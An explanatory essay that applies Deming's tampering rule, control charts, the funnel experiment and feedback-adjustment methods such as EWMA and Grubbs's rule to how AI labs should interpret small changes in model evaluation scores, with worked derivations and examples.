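# Deming's tampering rule and how AI labs respond to noisy evaluation scores

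## What counts as a signal, and what a lab can adjust

In quality control, tampering means adjusting a stable process in response to its ordinary variation. The idea comes from W. Edwards Deming (1900–1993), an American statistician known for his work with Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War. He taught that such adjustments make the output worse. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same problem when a test score changes and nobody yet knows why.

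Suppose a lab has just trained a new version of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. The previous version solved 71% of the problems in a programming test, and the new one solves 69%. Before training another version, the team has to decide whether to change anything. A faulty batch of data or a badly chosen setting could have caused the drop, but so could luck, since the same model rarely gets exactly the same score twice. If the data or the setting is to blame, the team should find the problem and fix it, but if the drop is just luck, the team has no reason to change anything in response.

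### Runs, recipes, checkpoints and evaluations

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and a training run is the computation that sets them. Software gives the model examples, or has it attempt tasks and grades the attempts. After each batch, the software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have given a better result. A run repeats this step many thousands of times. The recipe is the data, settings and methods that define the run, including which text goes in and in what proportions, how large each shift is, what behaviour earns a reward, and when to stop. During the run, the software saves copies of the model, known as checkpoints, so that the lab can resume from one after a crash, test it, or use it instead of the final version.

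An evaluation is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method that a lab uses to estimate a model's ability or behaviour. In a typical coding evaluation, the score is the share of problems for which the model's program passes every automatic check. Other evaluations measure conduct, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request.

Between training runs, the team evaluates the new model, compares its scores with the previous model's, reads samples of its output and checks the training record for anything odd. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a paper on the statistics of such comparisons, describes checking one model version against the next as the most routine evaluation in the field. The team then decides on the next training recipe. It may drop a source of data, add practice problems of a kind the model failed, or alter a setting, often after a trial on a smaller model. Several parts of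 the recipe have often changed at once, so even a real difference in score has more than one possible explanation.

### Common causes, special causes and the control chart

The control chart is the standard tool for telling chance variation from a fault. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced it in 1924 to decide when variation in manufactured parts deserved investigation. He distinguished causes that act on every item all the time, such as slight unevenness in the material, vibration and the limits of the machine, from specific events, such as a broken tool or a bad delivery. The first kind together produce common-cause variation, the scatter that remains when the process hasn't changed. The second kind push results beyond that scatter. Shewhart called them assignable causes, and Deming later used the term special causes.

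A process whose results show only common-cause variation is stable, and the range of its future results is predictable. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, compared the worker in such a process to a blindfolded person drawing handfuls from a mixture of black and white beans. The number of black beans varies between handfuls, and the worker cannot change the odds by taking more care.

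The line between the two kinds of cause depends partly on money. Shewhart (1939), in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, counted a cause as assignable only if finding it by experiment cost less than the discovery was worth, and noted that a change in costs could move a cause from one class to the other. In a factory the search may take an afternoon, but a lab that wants to know whether one ingredient of a training recipe lowered a score by two points may have to train the model again without it.

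A control chart plots results in order of arrival, with a line at their mean and limits three standard deviations above and below it. The standard deviation is the usual measure of scatter. The following invented record covers eleven runs of one unchanged recipe on the same coding evaluation.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
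| Score (%) | 70 | 69 | 72 | 71 | 68 | 69 | 68 | 70 | 72 | 71 | 69 |
| Distance from mean | 0 | −1 | +2 | +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +1 | −1 |

The first ten scores average 70. The usual method for single readings like these is to estimate the standard deviation from the gaps between neighbouring scores. A lasting shift partway through the record adds only one large gap, whereas it would inflate a standard deviation calculated directly from all the scores. The nine gaps sum to 15 points, an average of 1.67. Dividing by 1.128, the constant that relates the average gap to the standard deviation in normally distributed data, gives 1.48. Three times that is 4.4, so the limits are 65.6 and 74.4. The new score of 69 is well inside them.

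The team in the example compared the new score only with the last one. Both scores contain chance error, so the difference between them varies more than either score does, with a standard deviation of 1.48 × √2, or about 2.1 points. Even if the recipe never changed, the score would fall by two points or more in about one comparison in six.

Setting the limits at three standard deviations is a convention. If results follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, a stable process puts 0.27% of them outside the limits, according to *What are Control Charts?*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST. NIST calls a false-alarm rate of about two in a thousand arbitrary, and says the right figure depends on how many needless searches the people in charge will tolerate. For results that do not follow the normal distribution, *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot,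 Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) gives a ceiling of about 11%. The limits must also be calculated from a stable stretch of results. Shewhart thought fewer than 25 samples of four readings each would seldom if ever justify calling a process stable, so ten scores support provisional limits at best.

A signal is a result or pattern that common-cause variation would very rarely produce. The simplest signal is a point beyond a limit, but a pattern within the limits can also be a signal. NIST's example is a chart with the first 25 points above the centre line and the last five below it. This type of chart works best for detecting large shifts, and Zwetsloot and colleagues advise pairing it with methods that pool recent results to catch smaller ones.

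Investigating a signal may reveal a cause that is not a fault. Deming described a trucking company whose 150 drivers made 617 mistakes in a year, an average of 4.1 each. The company sent a driver the same letter after every mistake, whether it was the driver's only one that year or the fifteenth, and so blamed most of them for the system's ordinary error rate. If the mistakes had been distributed by chance alone, hardly any driver would have made 12 or more, but seven did. Those seven did differ from the rest, but the reason was that they had been working harder routes or covering unusually high mileage.

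### The tampering rule

The rule is that anyone who adjusts a stable process to make up for a single result, bad or good, will get worse results afterwards than if they had left it alone. Reshef, in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, traces it to page 327 of Deming's management book of the 1980s. In *Out of the Crisis*, Deming placed the rule in the chapter on common causes, special causes and stable systems. The same pages describe its best-known illustration, in which marbles drop through a funnel towards a target. *Using a Spreadsheet Version of Deming's Funnel Experiment* (2010) notes that he described the experiment again in a 1993 book. In a 1971 address in New Delhi, *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, Deming had already ranked confusion between common and special causes among the most serious mistakes of administration.

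A stable process can still be improved. In the 1975 paper, Deming wrote that workers should leave common-cause variation to chance but that their managers must not, because only managers can change the system that produces it. One of his cases was a small shoe manufacturer whose operators lost much of their time rethreading sewing machines. The owner blamed inexperience and carelessness, but the trouble affected every machine and every operator. That suggested a shared cause, and a few tests traced it to cheap thread.

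The owner's change of thread was an improvement rather than tampering because it was based on a pattern across the whole shop, followed by a test. By the same standard, a lab improves its recipe when it removes a data source that a controlled trial showed to be harmful. If the lab's process is stable, removing that source because the latest score was 69 is tampering, even though the edit looks the same from outside.

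Deming also described the opposite mistake, failing to adjust a process that needs it, and offered control limits as the way to minimize the combined loss from both. A lab that ignored every fall in its scores would never tamper, but it would sooner or later miss a real change. Some real changes are large enough to be obvious. *Beyond the Mean* cites a drop in the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers, from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. A real loss of two points is harder to detect because it looks the same as no loss on a chart like the one above.

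### Four responses to a score

An AI lab can "adjust" in very different ways. After a score of 69, the team has at least four options.

The lab can change the training recipe for its next run. Deming wrote his rule for this kind of action, in which a worker adjusts a machine's settings after seeing a result. If the two-point difference in score was due to chance, the lab has reacted to noise, and any damage appears in the models it trains afterwards.

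A lab can also choose among finished candidates, for instance by keeping the 71% model in service or going back to an earlier checkpoint. This doesn't change any process, but it risks selecting on noise, in which case the winner owes its place partly to luck and its score overstates its ability. Deming discussed a similar case, in which a personnel manager wanted to give a monthly prize and half a day off to whichever of 50 operators had the lowest share of defects, although the work of all 50 was already stable. Deming called the prize a lottery and didn't object to it as long as it was called one. The harm would come when conscientious losers looked for what they had done wrong, changed their methods and made their work more variable. A lab runs the same risk if it picks the luckiest of several equal runs and builds the next recipe around it.

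The team can also hold or allow a release. It then compares the result with a release limit, a score or failure rate beyond which the lab has said it will not release a model, or not without further safeguards. Release limits differ from control limits in a way Shewhart described for manufactured parts. Tolerance limits are for judging a part already made, while control limits, which generally lie inside them, direct attention to the process that will make the next one. A part can fall outside the control limits and still be good enough to use, and a stable process can produce parts that fail the requirement. A model can therefore breach a release limit with no signal that anything about the recipe has changed, and the lab still has to decide what to do with that model.

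The team can also evaluate the same checkpoint again, which leaves the process unchanged. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a proposed standard for testing language models on software engineering, treats each answer as one observation from a random process, even when the prompt, the model and its settings stay fixed. Because repeats take money, time and computing power, it ties their number to the precision the decision needs. Repeating an evaluation averages out the luck in the model's answers, but not the luck in the training run or the choice of questions. And a team that retests only its disappointing models, keeping the better score each time, will bias its record upwards. If repeat scores have a standard deviation of one point, the higher of two is on average 0.56 points above the true value.

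Management writing uses "tampering" more loosely than this. The Deming Institute's examples include changing company policy in response to the latest employee satisfaction survey. That may be a fair warning to managers, but the argument behind the rule concerns a repeated process in which someone adjusts a setting after each result. Of the four responses, only changing the recipe fits that description.

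### The conditions the rule depends on

Even for changes of recipe, the rule does not hold everywhere. In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, Macgregor (1990) accepted that adjustment can increase variation, but pointed out that the conditions for this are rare in continuous process industries such as oil refining, where active control towards a target had worked very well for decades. Advantive's *Statistical Process Control 101*, a software vendor's guide, gives two conditions for the rule, that the process is in statistical control and that it is centred on its target. Three more are implicit in Deming's experiment with marbles and a funnel, and all five need to be tested against what AI labs do.

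1. The process is stable. Shewhart warned that a factory cannot reach this state in a day, or for a product of which it makes only a few pieces. A lab may train only a few large models in a year.
2. It is already on target. If the average result is off, leaving the process alone repeats the same miss every time.
3. The aim is to hold it there. A machinist wants the next shaft to match the last one, whereas a lab usually wants the next model to beat it.
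4. Each adjustment answers the latest result in full. The fraction of an observed error that an adjustment corrects is its gain, and the condition is a gain of 1. A team that sees a two-point fall and makes a change worth half a point has used a gain of a quarter.
5. Errors in both directions cost the same. A shaft slightly too thick may be no worse than one slightly too thin, but releasing a dangerous model and delaying a safe one by a month are mistakes of very different sizes.

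## Deming's funnel experiment and what it assumes

The funnel experiment is a tabletop demonstration of the harm tampering does. A stand holds a funnel at a fixed height above a sheet of paper with a target marked on it. The experimenter drops a marble through the funnel, waits for it to roll to a stop, and marks the spot. The marble rarely stops in the same place twice, even if nobody has touched the funnel. The experimenter tries to get the marbles to stop as close to the target as possible, and can change only the position of the funnel.

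*Tampering Dynamics*, by Georgantzas and Orsini, reports that Deming credited the experiment to Lloyd Nelson, director of statistical methods at the Nashua Corporation, although a Deming Institute page says Deming devised it himself. Nashua had hired Nelson on Deming's advice, according to the New Zealand quality organisation NZOQ. Deming also acknowledged Lord Rayleigh's work on vibration and sound, and Frank Grubbs's work on the best way to converge on a target.

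### The four rules

Deming gave four rules for placing the funnel before the next drop.

1. Leave it aimed at the target.
2. Move it from its current position by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction.
3. Measure the last miss from the target, then place the funnel that far from the target on the other side.
4. Place it directly over the spot where the last marble stopped.

Rules 2 and 3 sound alike but usually put the funnel in different places. Suppose the funnel is 2 cm to the right of the target and the marble stops 5 cm to the right of the target. Under rule 2, the funnel moves 5 cm left from its current position, which puts it 3 cm left of the target. Under rule 3, it moves to a point 5 cm left of the target.

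Published versions of rule 3 differ by a minus sign. Deming wrote z for the landing point measured from the target, and Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, citing *Out of the Crisis*, places the funnel at minus z. Pyzdek, in *Tampering effects and diagnosis*, cites the same book but omits the minus sign, which turns rule 3 into rule 4. Pyzdek's own explanation of rule 3, in which someone aims 10 units low after a result 10 units high, fits only the version with the minus sign. A table of 15 drops from Deming's *The New Economics*, which Reshef reproduces, shows that the minus sign belongs there. Under rule 3, the second marble stops 3 units to the left of the target, and the funnel is 3 units to the right for the third drop.

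### Ten drops by hand

The first ten drops in Deming's table are enough to compare rules 1 and 2. Positive numbers are to the right of the target and negative numbers to the left. The first row gives the chance error of each drop, which is how far the marble strayed from the point under the funnel. Under rule 1 the funnel stays over the target, so this row also gives the marble's distance from the target.

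| Drop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance error, and result under rule 1 | 0 | −3 | +3 | +2 | +5 | −5 | +2 | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| Funnel position under rule 2 | 0 | 0 | +3 | −3 | −2 | −5 | +5 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Result under rule 2 | 0 | −3 | +6 | −1 | +3 | −10 | +7 | 0 | −4 | +3 |

Under rule 2, each result is the funnel's position plus a chance error. At drop 5 the funnel is at −2 and the marble strays 5 to the right, so it stops at +3. The experimenter then moves the funnel 3 to the left, to −5. The next marble strays 5 to the left and stops at −10, twice as far from the target as it would have been if the funnel had stayed over the target.

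The squared misses add up to 85 under rule 1 and 229 under rule 2. The worst miss grows from 5 units to 10.

### Why full correction doubles the variance

Write a for the funnel's position at a given drop, e for the chance error and z for the landing point, with a small k for the number of the drop. Then

zₖ = aₖ + eₖ.

We assume that the chance errors average zero and have the same variance, s² (the square of the standard deviation), at every drop. We also assume that they are independent, so one error gives no information about the next. These assumptions are a strict form of the stability condition. The real marble moves in two dimensions, but the same algebra applies to each direction separately.

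Under rule 1, a is always zero, so the marble lands at eₖ and the variance of the results is s². This step assumes the process is on target. If the funnel pointed a distance b to one side, the average squared miss would be s² + b², and leaving the funnel alone would never remove the extra b².

Under rule 2, the funnel's next position is its old position minus the last miss:

aₖ₊₁ = aₖ − zₖ = aₖ − (aₖ + eₖ) = −eₖ.

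The old position cancels, and the next marble lands at

zₖ₊₁ = eₖ₊₁ − eₖ.

A random error in one drop does not carry over to the next. Moving the funnel under rule 2 therefore adds the previous error, with its sign reversed, to the next marble's own error. Because the two errors are independent, their variances add, and the results have variance 2s². Their standard deviation is √2 times as large as under rule 1, an increase of 41%.

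The sum of 229 in the worked example is more than double 85 because ten drops are a small sample. The chance errors contribute 85, and the reversed errors from the previous drops contribute 84. The other 60 arose because consecutive errors happened to fall on opposite sides more than on the same side, most obviously at drops 5 and 6. Over many independent drops, that last contribution averages out to zero.

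If neighbouring errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance under rule 2 is 2s²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than the s² from leaving the funnel alone when ρ is above one half. In a process that drifts, the last error helps predict the next one, so correcting for it can help. Rule 2 also removes a constant offset b, because b appears in both errors and cancels. If the funnel starts more than one standard deviation off target, rule 2 gives a smaller average squared miss than leaving it there.

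Using variance about the target to measure harm also assumes that the aim is to hit a fixed point and that a miss to the left is exactly as bad as an equal miss to the right. Variance counts the two misses equally because squaring removes the sign.

Olsen quotes Deming as saying that the experiment was meant to show the "unbelievable losses" from over-adjustment. A 41% increase in standard deviation causes a much larger increase in the number of rejects. Suppose a part fails inspection if it is more than 3s from the target, and the errors are normally distributed. Under rule 1, 0.27% of parts fail. Under rule 2, the same limits are only 2.12 standard deviations from the target, so 3.4% fail, more than twelve times as many.

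### Rules 3 and 4

Under rule 4 the funnel goes to the last landing point, so the next marble lands at

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + eₖ₊₁.

Each result is the sum of all the chance errors so far, and after k drops its variance is ks². This is a random walk, in which each step starts where the last one ended. After 100 drops, the standard deviation of the marble's position is ten times what it was at the first drop. Pyzdek gives the example of an expert who trains a group of people, who then train others, and so on. Small departures from what the expert taught accumulate because nobody goes back to it. Olsen's factory example is an operator who matches the colour of each item to the previous item instead of to the target colour.

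Under rule 3 the funnel goes to −zₖ, and the next marble lands at

zₖ₊₁ = −zₖ + eₖ₊₁.

Written out in full, each result is the latest error minus the one before it, plus the one before that, and so on. The variance is again ks², but the marble tends to land on alternate sides of the target. Pyzdek writes that a system under this rule "explodes", and Georgantzas and Orsini describe an accelerating swing. The swings grow more slowly than these descriptions suggest. The variance has no upper limit, but the typical swing grows only with the square root of the number of drops, so each further increase of the same size takes more drops than the last.

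Deming's 15 drops show how much luck can affect the results. Under rule 3, the marble reached +16 on the seventh drop and was back at 0 on the fifteenth. Under rule 4, the same chance errors never took it more than 7 units from the target, even though the two rules have the same variance in theory. Rule 3 did worse in this run because neighbouring errors often had opposite signs. The rule reverses the sign of every other error before adding them up, so these errors accumulated instead of cancelling.

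Of the three adjusting rules, rule 2 is closest to what a careful person does after a bad result. It corrects toward the target, and its results stay within a steady range. Pyzdek notes that the loss can therefore go unnoticed indefinitely. One of his examples is a technician who checks a gauge once against a standard and resets it by the difference.

### Partial correction costs much less

Rule 2 corrects the whole of the last error, which is a gain of 1. Most people who adjust something correct only part of the error, and the derivation extends to that case. With a gain of g, the funnel moves by g times the last miss:

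aₖ₊₁ = aₖ − gzₖ = (1 − g)aₖ − geₖ.

After many drops the variance of the funnel's position settles at a constant value, which can be called A. The position at any drop depends only on earlier errors, so it is independent of the new one, and the variances of the two terms add:

A = (1 − g)²A + g²s².

Solving for A gives gs²/(2 − g). The marble's variance is the funnel's variance plus the variance of the new chance error:

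gs²/(2 − g) + s² = 2s²/(2 − g).

This is s² when g = 0, as under rule 1, and 2s² when g = 1, as under rule 2. The table adds some values of g between 0 and 1 and one above 1. It also shows the share of results more than 3s from the target if the errors are normally distributed.

| Gain | Variance | Standard deviation | Beyond 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00s² | 1.00s | 0.27% |
| 0.2 | 1.11s² | 1.05s | 0.44% |
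| 0.5 | 1.33s² | 1.15s | 0.94% |
| 1 | 2.00s² | 1.41s | 3.4% |
| 1.5 | 4.00s² | 2.00s | 13.4% |

A gain of 0.2 therefore increases the variance by 11%, while full correction doubles it. Overcorrecting with a gain of 1.5 quadruples the variance, and at a gain of 2 or more it grows without limit.

Small gains add little variance because the funnel's position then depends on an average of many past errors. Statisticians call this an exponentially weighted moving average, in which each older result counts for a fixed fraction of the next newer one. Course notes from Montana State University give the same variance fraction, λ/(2 − λ), in the control limits for charts of such averages, where λ is the gain. They also give the variance after i results, which is the long-run variance multiplied by 1 − (1 − λ)²ⁱ. At a gain of 0.2, about nine-tenths of the extra variance is present after five adjustments.

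Pyzdek states that adjusting a controlled process will always increase its variation. Under the funnel's assumptions, this is true of any gain above zero, but the size of the increase depends on the gain. A gain of 0.2 raises the variance by only 11%. Detecting that difference from the scatter of results would take more than a thousand drops with the adjustment and as many without it, whereas a few dozen would be enough to detect the effect of full correction. An 11% increase may also be acceptable if there is a fair chance that the process is drifting.

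If the coding team's training runs met every other condition, responding to each score with a gain of a quarter would raise the standard deviation of the team's scores from 1.48 points to 1.58. Correcting the whole difference every time would raise it to 2.09.

### A test with a catapult

The derivation also assumes that the experimenter can put the funnel exactly where they want it. Students at Ohio University found it harder to adjust a toy catapult that exactly. Shraim (2018), in *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, asked a team of three volunteers to fire it in three stages, without telling them the purpose. In the first stage, they left the settings alone. In the second, they tried to hit a target at 80 inches, adjusting whatever they liked, including the stretch of the rubber band and the elevation. In the third, they stopped adjusting, held the catapult steady and released it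 the same way each time.

The upper and lower control limits were 11.1 inches apart in the first stage, 28.1 in the second and 8.9 in the third. Deming would have predicted the direction of the change, but full correction alone doesn't explain its size. Shraim calculated the limits from the gaps between neighbouring shots, and full correction widens those gaps more than it widens the overall scatter. The gap between neighbouring results has variance 6s² under rule 2, against 2s² under rule 1, so the distance between the limits should have grown by a factor of √3, to about 19 inches rather than 28.1.

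The other nine inches could be luck, since this was one team and a short series of shots. Overcorrection or imprecise corrections would also produce them. If every adjustment misses its intended setting by a random amount with variance t², the results under rule 2 have variance 2s² + t², so an unneeded adjustment adds more variance when its effect is harder to predict. Moving a funnel 3 cm to the left is easy, but nobody can be sure in advance how many inches a slightly looser rubber band will take off a shot.

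Practice might partly explain the smaller scatter in the third stage, but Shraim argued that it would have reduced the variation in the second stage too.

The untouched catapult averaged 82.1 inches, and the adjustments brought the average to 78.9, slightly nearer to the target of 80. In the third stage, when the students had no target, the shots were most consistent but averaged 84.1. Anyone who then wanted to hit 80 inches would have had a good reason to adjust the catapult once, by about four inches. If the shots have variance s², a single correction based on the average of n shots adds only s²/n, an increase of 4% for 25 shots.

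### What Deming recommended instead

According to Reshef, Deming wrote in *The New Economics* that a stable process may still produce defective items, and that acting on the process because of one of them is tampering. Many managers would find this hard to accept, because a defect looks like proof that something has gone wrong.

Deming's 1975 paper describes a worker who made wheels. Inspectors tested the wheels' balance in groups of three, and every group's average fell inside the control limits. The worker would still make a defective wheel occasionally. The inspectors could reject it, but the worker could not learn from it how to make the next one better. Deming calculated that cutting the faults of the system to 75% of their current level would bring nearly all the wheels within the specification. The managers were disappointed, because they had expected the trouble to clear up once the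 workers put in their best efforts.

Deming's rule allows changes that address the cause of the trouble, such as the shoe manufacturer's change of thread. In Reshef's summary, Deming defined tampering as action on a system that leaves the fundamental cause of the trouble untouched. In the funnel experiment, the scatter comes from the marble's drop and roll, so lowering the funnel or using a softer surface might reduce it, but moving the funnel sideways cannot. Deming wrote in 1975 that mechanical feedback devices, which automatically adjust a process to hold a dimension within bounds, were sometimes helpful, but that they could waste material and machine time and did not improve the system.

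His method for finding a real improvement was the plan-do-study-act cycle. Moen, in *Foundation and History of the PDSA Cycle*, traces it from a cycle that Shewhart published in 1939 to Deming's last version in 1993. The diagram in the Deming Institute's *The PDSA Cycle* has four steps:

- Plan a change or a test, aimed at improvement.
- Do it, preferably on a small scale.
- Study the results, including what went wrong.
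- Act by adopting the change, abandoning it, or going through the cycle again.

Rule 2 also produces a long series of changes, but each one lasts for a single drop, so the experimenter never learns whether a position was any good. In the cycle, a change stays in place until there are enough results to compare with the earlier ones. In *The Funnel Experiment with Brian Hwarng*, Hunter likewise advises organisations to measure results over time and experiment through the cycle instead of reacting to individual results.

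Two golfers in Deming's 1975 paper show what the study step can reveal. Deming charted their average scores before and after they took lessons. The experienced golfer's chart showed that the lessons had accomplished nothing, which Deming put down to ingrained technique. The beginner's scores were out of control before the lessons and stable afterwards, with a considerably lower (better) average. A single round after the lessons could have misled either golfer about their effect.

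## When it is right to adjust without a signal

In Deming's experiment, the marbles' average position moves only when someone moves the funnel. Other industrial statisticians accepted the funnel's algebra but replied that most real processes drift on their own, and that the people who run them should often make small corrections without waiting for a signal. *EWMA and industrial applications to feedback adjustment and control* confirms Deming's rule for independent results, by theory and by simulation. It also says that Shewhart's control chart came about after managers at a Western Electric plant approached him because adjustments often made matters worse. But it notes that the averages of many industrial processes shift and drift, so their results are not independent.

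### Processes that drift

MacGregor based his objection on the continuous process industries, where one result usually helps predict the next. *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) attributes this to changes in raw material, which affect the product at once and keep affecting it because tanks mix new material with old, plants recover and reuse chemicals, and equipment responds slowly.

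The statistician George Box extended the argument to every process. In *Quality Improvement* (1991), he wrote that machines wear out and lose their adjustment, and that the people who run them forget things and misunderstand each other. He called stability "an unnatural state that requires a great deal of effort to achieve". In *On-Line Process Control* (2008), Kacker and Zhang also say that manufacturing and measurement processes usually drift, and conclude that the standard methods of statistical process control are unsuitable for adjusting them during production.

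*Statistical control by monitoring and feedback adjustment* (Box and Luceño, 1997) makes the fullest version of the case. *Process Management in a Non-Stationary World*, a consultant's summary of the book's argument, says that the inputs that make a process drift are often drifting too, and that removing the drift is often impossible or too expensive. It calls the funnel a useful special case that gives no general guidance.

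Box's claim that all processes drift rests on examples and an analogy with the second law of thermodynamics, so only a particular process's own record can show that it drifts. If the record does show drift, Box argued, the operator needs to estimate how far off the process is now, whereas a control chart, like a significance test, tests whether a deviation is too large to be chance. Box compared adjustment to steering a car to keep it near the middle of a lane. A driver who waited for statistically significant evidence of having left the middle would stray further than necessary.

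### The drift model and the best forecast

Box and Luceño's method starts from a model of drift known as the integrated moving average. Write y for the results a process would give if nobody adjusted it, and u for the surprise in each result, meaning the part that earlier results could not have predicted. The surprises average zero and are independent of each other. The model is

yₖ₊₁ − yₖ = uₖ₊₁ − θuₖ,

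where θ (theta) is a number from 0 to 1. Each surprise appears in full in the result where it occurs. A fraction θ of it then disappears, and the remaining 1 − θ stays in every later result.

If θ is 1, no part of a surprise lasts, and the process is as stable as the untouched funnel. If θ is 0, every surprise lasts in full and the results follow a random walk. Most processes that drift have a θ between 0 and 1.

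The best forecast of the next result is the previous forecast plus the lasting part of the latest surprise. The surprise is the latest result minus its forecast, so

new forecast = old forecast + (1 − θ)(latest result − old forecast)

= θ × old forecast + (1 − θ) × latest result.

This is an exponentially weighted moving average, the same kind that appeared in the funnel with partial correction. Old results count for less because the process has moved since they were measured. The latest result is the most up to date, but part of it is error that won't last, so it doesn't get all the weight.

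To put the next result on target, the operator cancels the deviation they forecast. If they also did this last time, they expected the latest result to be on target, so its whole error is surprise. Only a fraction 1 − θ of that error will last, so the best gain is 1 − θ. Leaving the process alone is right when θ is 1, and full correction, which doubled the variance in the funnel experiment, is right when θ is 0.

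### A worked example

Suppose the true level of a process changes by a random amount with variance 1 between runs, and each measurement adds an independent error with variance 4. Write m for the true level's distance from the target, d for the drift and e for the measurement error. With a gain of g,

mₖ₊₁ = mₖ − g(mₖ + eₖ) + dₖ₊₁ = (1 − g)mₖ − geₖ + dₖ₊₁.

The three terms are independent, so their variances add. Once the variance of m has settled at a constant value A,

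A = (1 − g)²A + 4g² + 1,

which gives

A = (1 + 4g²)/(g(2 − g)).

A low gain lets the drift build up, while a high gain feeds more measurement error into the process. The table also shows the variance that the same adjustments would cause if the level did not drift.

| Gain | Variance of the true level, with drift | Variance of the true level, without drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | grows by 1 every run | 0 |
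| 0.1 | 5.47 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 3.22 | 0.44 |
| 0.39 | 2.56 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.00 |

The best gain is about 0.39, which corresponds to a θ of 0.61. The forecast then gives 39% of its weight to the latest result, 24% to the one before, 15% to the one before that, and so on. If a result is 5 units too high, the operator lowers the setting by about 2.

Full correction is still a poor choice because it produces almost twice as much variance as the best gain, but it is better than leaving the process unadjusted for long. If the process starts on target and nobody adjusts it, the variance of its level reaches 5 by the sixth run and keeps growing.

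The best gain depends on how fast the process drifts compared with how noisy the measurements are, and an operator may not know either well. A rough guess is often good enough. A gain of 0.2 is about half the best value here, but it still lowers the variance to 3.22. If the process is actually stable, the same gain adds only 11% to the variance, as it did with the funnel.

*Process Management in a Non-Stationary World* reports that Box and Luceño suggested a gain of 0.2 as reasonable for a range of practical situations. Its author simulated a process whose best gain was 0.5 and found that 0.2 worked nearly as well. According to the model, the lower gain would make the variance of the results 25% larger than the minimum and their standard deviation 12% larger.

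### Two tests on industrial data

Box illustrated the method with 100 thickness readings from a very thin metallic coating. The target was 80, and the thickness drifted far from it even after other attempts to stabilize the process. Operators could change the thickness by changing the rate at which the metal was deposited. Box estimated θ at 0.8, so the best gain was 0.2. A reading of 92 was 12 units too thick, so the operator had to reduce the thickness by 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 units. Each unit of deposition rate changed the thickness by 1.2 units, so this meant lowering the rate by two units.

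Box calculated that adjusting after every reading would have reduced the average squared miss to less than a fifth of what it was. A θ of 0.8 means that the drift variance is one-twentieth of the measurement variance. Drift that small is hard to see between one reading and the next, but over 100 readings its variance grows to five times the measurement variance. Box's calculation may somewhat overstate the improvement, because he used the same 100 readings to estimate θ and to test the rule.

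Vander Wiel and colleagues describe a trial in live production at a General Electric polymer resin plant. Operators tried to give every batch the same viscosity by adjusting the amount of catalyst. Using records of 106 batches from one reactor, the researchers estimated that viscosity would typically have missed its target by 6.0 units without any adjustments. The operators' adjustments had reduced this to 4.15 units, so they were right to intervene. A feedback rule would have reduced it further, to 2.96.

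This rule differed in its details from the one above, because the plant's drift tended to fade. After the plant adopted it and began charting the results, the standard deviation of viscosity fell by 35%. Engineers were making other improvements at the same time, but the plant's staff gave the new system much of the credit.

### A process that starts off target

A process that doesn't drift may still need adjusting if someone has set it up wrongly. Frank Grubbs, whose work Deming acknowledged, studied a machine that starts a production run with an unknown offset. His rule corrects the whole of the first error, half of the second, a third of the third, and so on.

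Suppose the machine starts 6 units too high and the first three chance errors are +2, −4 and +3. The first part comes out at +8, so the operator lowers the setting by 8, which leaves the machine 2 units too low. The second part comes out at −6. The operator corrects half of this, raising the setting by 3, and the machine is now 1 unit too high. The third part comes out at +4. The operator corrects a third of this, lowering the setting by 4/3, which leaves the machine one-third of a unit too low.

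The algebra shows why the fractions shrink. If the original offset is b, the first result is b + e₁, and correcting all of it leaves an offset of −e₁. The second result is then e₂ − e₁, and correcting half of it leaves

−e₁ − (e₂ − e₁)/2 = −(e₁ + e₂)/2.

After n adjustments, the remaining offset is minus the average of the first n chance errors. If each chance error has variance s², their average has variance s²/n. The first correction removes the original offset but introduces a new error, and each later correction reduces the variance of that error.

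The rule starts like rule 2 of the funnel experiment and gradually turns into rule 1. After 100 parts it corrects only a hundredth of each new error, and the operator might as well stop adjusting. Rip Stauffer, who taught quality control in the US Department of the Navy, made a similar point in a comment on Wheeler's *The Secret of Process Adjustment* (2013). Stauffer wrote that Marines adjust their sights after looking at a group of shots rather than the last shot, and leave the sights alone once the group is centred.

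Trietsch (1998), in *The Harmonic Rule for Process Setup Adjustment with Quadratic Loss*, notes that Grubbs proved his rule is the best at every step when the loss grows with the square of the miss. The proof applies only if the process doesn't shift again after setup. If it shifts after the hundredth part, the rule will barely correct for the shift, because by then each adjustment is only about one-hundredth of the measured miss. *Small sample performance of some statistical setup adjustment methods* (2003) found that over short production runs, both Grubbs's rule and a simple controller that adds up past errors handled a variety of setup errors well.

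### Shrinkage

Grubbs's rule corrects all of the first error because it assumes the operator knows nothing about the offset beforehand. Operators usually know something. If past setups have nearly always been within a unit or two of the target, a first result 8 units too high is probably mostly chance.

Shrinkage means discounting an observed error in proportion to how noisy it is. Suppose the offset b averages zero over many setups and has variance t², which is its prior variance, and the chance error e has variance s². If the operator corrects a fraction c of the observed error b + e, the remaining offset is

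b − c(b + e) = (1 − c)b − ce,

and its average squared size is (1 − c)²t² + c²s². This is smallest when

c = t²/(t² + s²).

The best single correction is the observed error times t²/(t² + s²), where t² is the prior variance of the offset and s² is the variance of the chance error. If t² is 1 and s² is 4, the operator should correct one-fifth of the observed error. If the two variances are equal, the operator should correct half. Full correction is best only when there is no chance error, but it is close to best when the likely offset is much larger than the chance error.

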